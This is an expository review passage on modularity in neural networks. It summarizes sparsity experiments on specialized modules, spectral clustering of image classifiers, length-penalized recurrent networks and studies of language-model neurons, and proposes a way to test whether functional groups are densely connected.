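Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested a network under conditions that strongly favored specialization. It had two modules of 100 neurons, with full connections inside each and a limited number between them. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to identify the first module's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the second module's digit otherwise. Each module could recognize its own digit and send the other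 module only whether that digit was odd.

They measured structure with *Q*, the share of connections that lie inside the modules minus the share expected from random wiring. If a fraction *p* of the possible connections between the modules exists, then

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2 × (1 + *p*))

With no connections between the modules, *Q* is 0.5, its highest value. With a tenth of them, it is 0.41. To measure function, the researchers tested how much each module knew about each digit and calculated

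specialization = (score on own digit − score on the other digit) / (sum of the two scores)

A module that scores 90% on its own digit and 30% on the other has a specialization of 0.5. On two of three measures, specialization began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49, that is, when there were fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On the third, which used weight masks, it rose substantially only above about 0.4. Below about 0.4, the modules looked separate in the weight graph, but each handled both digits.

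Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that modules specialized more when they had few neurons or few connections between them, and when one digit gave little information about the other. If both modules saw both digits, they specialized mainly when neither module was large enough to handle both alone. Specialization also changed while the network processed a single input, depending on when information arrived. In these small networks, a clean structural division is therefore poor evidence of a functional one, even when the task has two obvious parts.

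Ordinary training doesn't create modules this clean, but the groups it does create may still be more than accidents. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, divided image classifiers into groups by spectral clustering and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured a group's importance by disabling it and recording the loss of accuracy:

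relative importance = 2 × loss from the group / (loss from the group + average loss from random groups)

If disabling a group lowers accuracy by 3 points and disabling a random group lowers it by 1 on average, the group's relative importance is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. A value of 1 means that the group matters as much as a random one does on average. With groups based only on weights, the average was 1.21 for VGG-16, a large photograph classifier, and 1.12 for a small digit classifier. It was below 1 for the other three types of network, and as low as 0.68 in one case. Clustering found a larger number of very important groups than chance would produce, but the typical group often mattered less than a random one.

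For each group, Hod and colleagues also generated a picture that excited its neurons as strongly as possible. Clustered groups usually responded more strongly to their picture than random groups did, which suggests that their neurons respond to compatible features. But the groups did not correspond to classes of object, such as dogs. Disabling a clustered group often spread the damage across classes more evenly than disabling a random group did. The method can identify groups that may be worth examining, but it doesn't show what they do.

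Groups found from the weights did about as well on these tests as groups of neurons with correlated activity. This is the best evidence that the weights of an ordinary network contain information about function at this scale, though it comes only from image classifiers.

The two kinds of module coincide more clearly in *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023), because the training pushes them together. The researchers applied the length penalty to a recurrent network with 400 hidden neurons on a square grid, trained on 20 simple cognitive tasks. About 100 neurons remained important after training. The researchers grouped these by the tasks they took part in and found that neurons from the same functional group were neighbors on the grid significantly more often than in 10,000 random rearrangements. Networks with no penalty, or with one that ignored length, showed no such pattern.

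That comparison may understate how modular ordinary networks are. Without a length penalty, a neuron's place on the grid is arbitrary, so nothing makes neurons from the same functional group neighbors, even if they are strongly connected. The experiment shows that penalizing long connections brings related neurons together, and that the network can still do its tasks well. It doesn't show whether functional groups in an ordinary network have dense connections.

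The studies of language models also leave this open, because none of them found functional groups and then compared the connections inside the groups with those between groups. Han and colleagues measured which neurons a task needs, but not how strongly those neurons affect each other. Bhandari and colleagues linked matrices by the skills they share, and Yu and colleagues grouped neurons by activity.

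Researchers could make that comparison by calculating the virtual weights between the neurons that Han and colleagues identified, with random neurons from the same layers as a control. They would need to weight the connections by their effect on the output, not by their size alone. Han and colleagues found that language neurons are also common in early layers, while reasoning neurons are mostly in later ones, and suggest that the language neurons process the question before the reasoning neurons use it. If so, some of the strongest useful connections may run between the groups rather than within them, and clustering the weights would tend to merge neurons that do different jobs.
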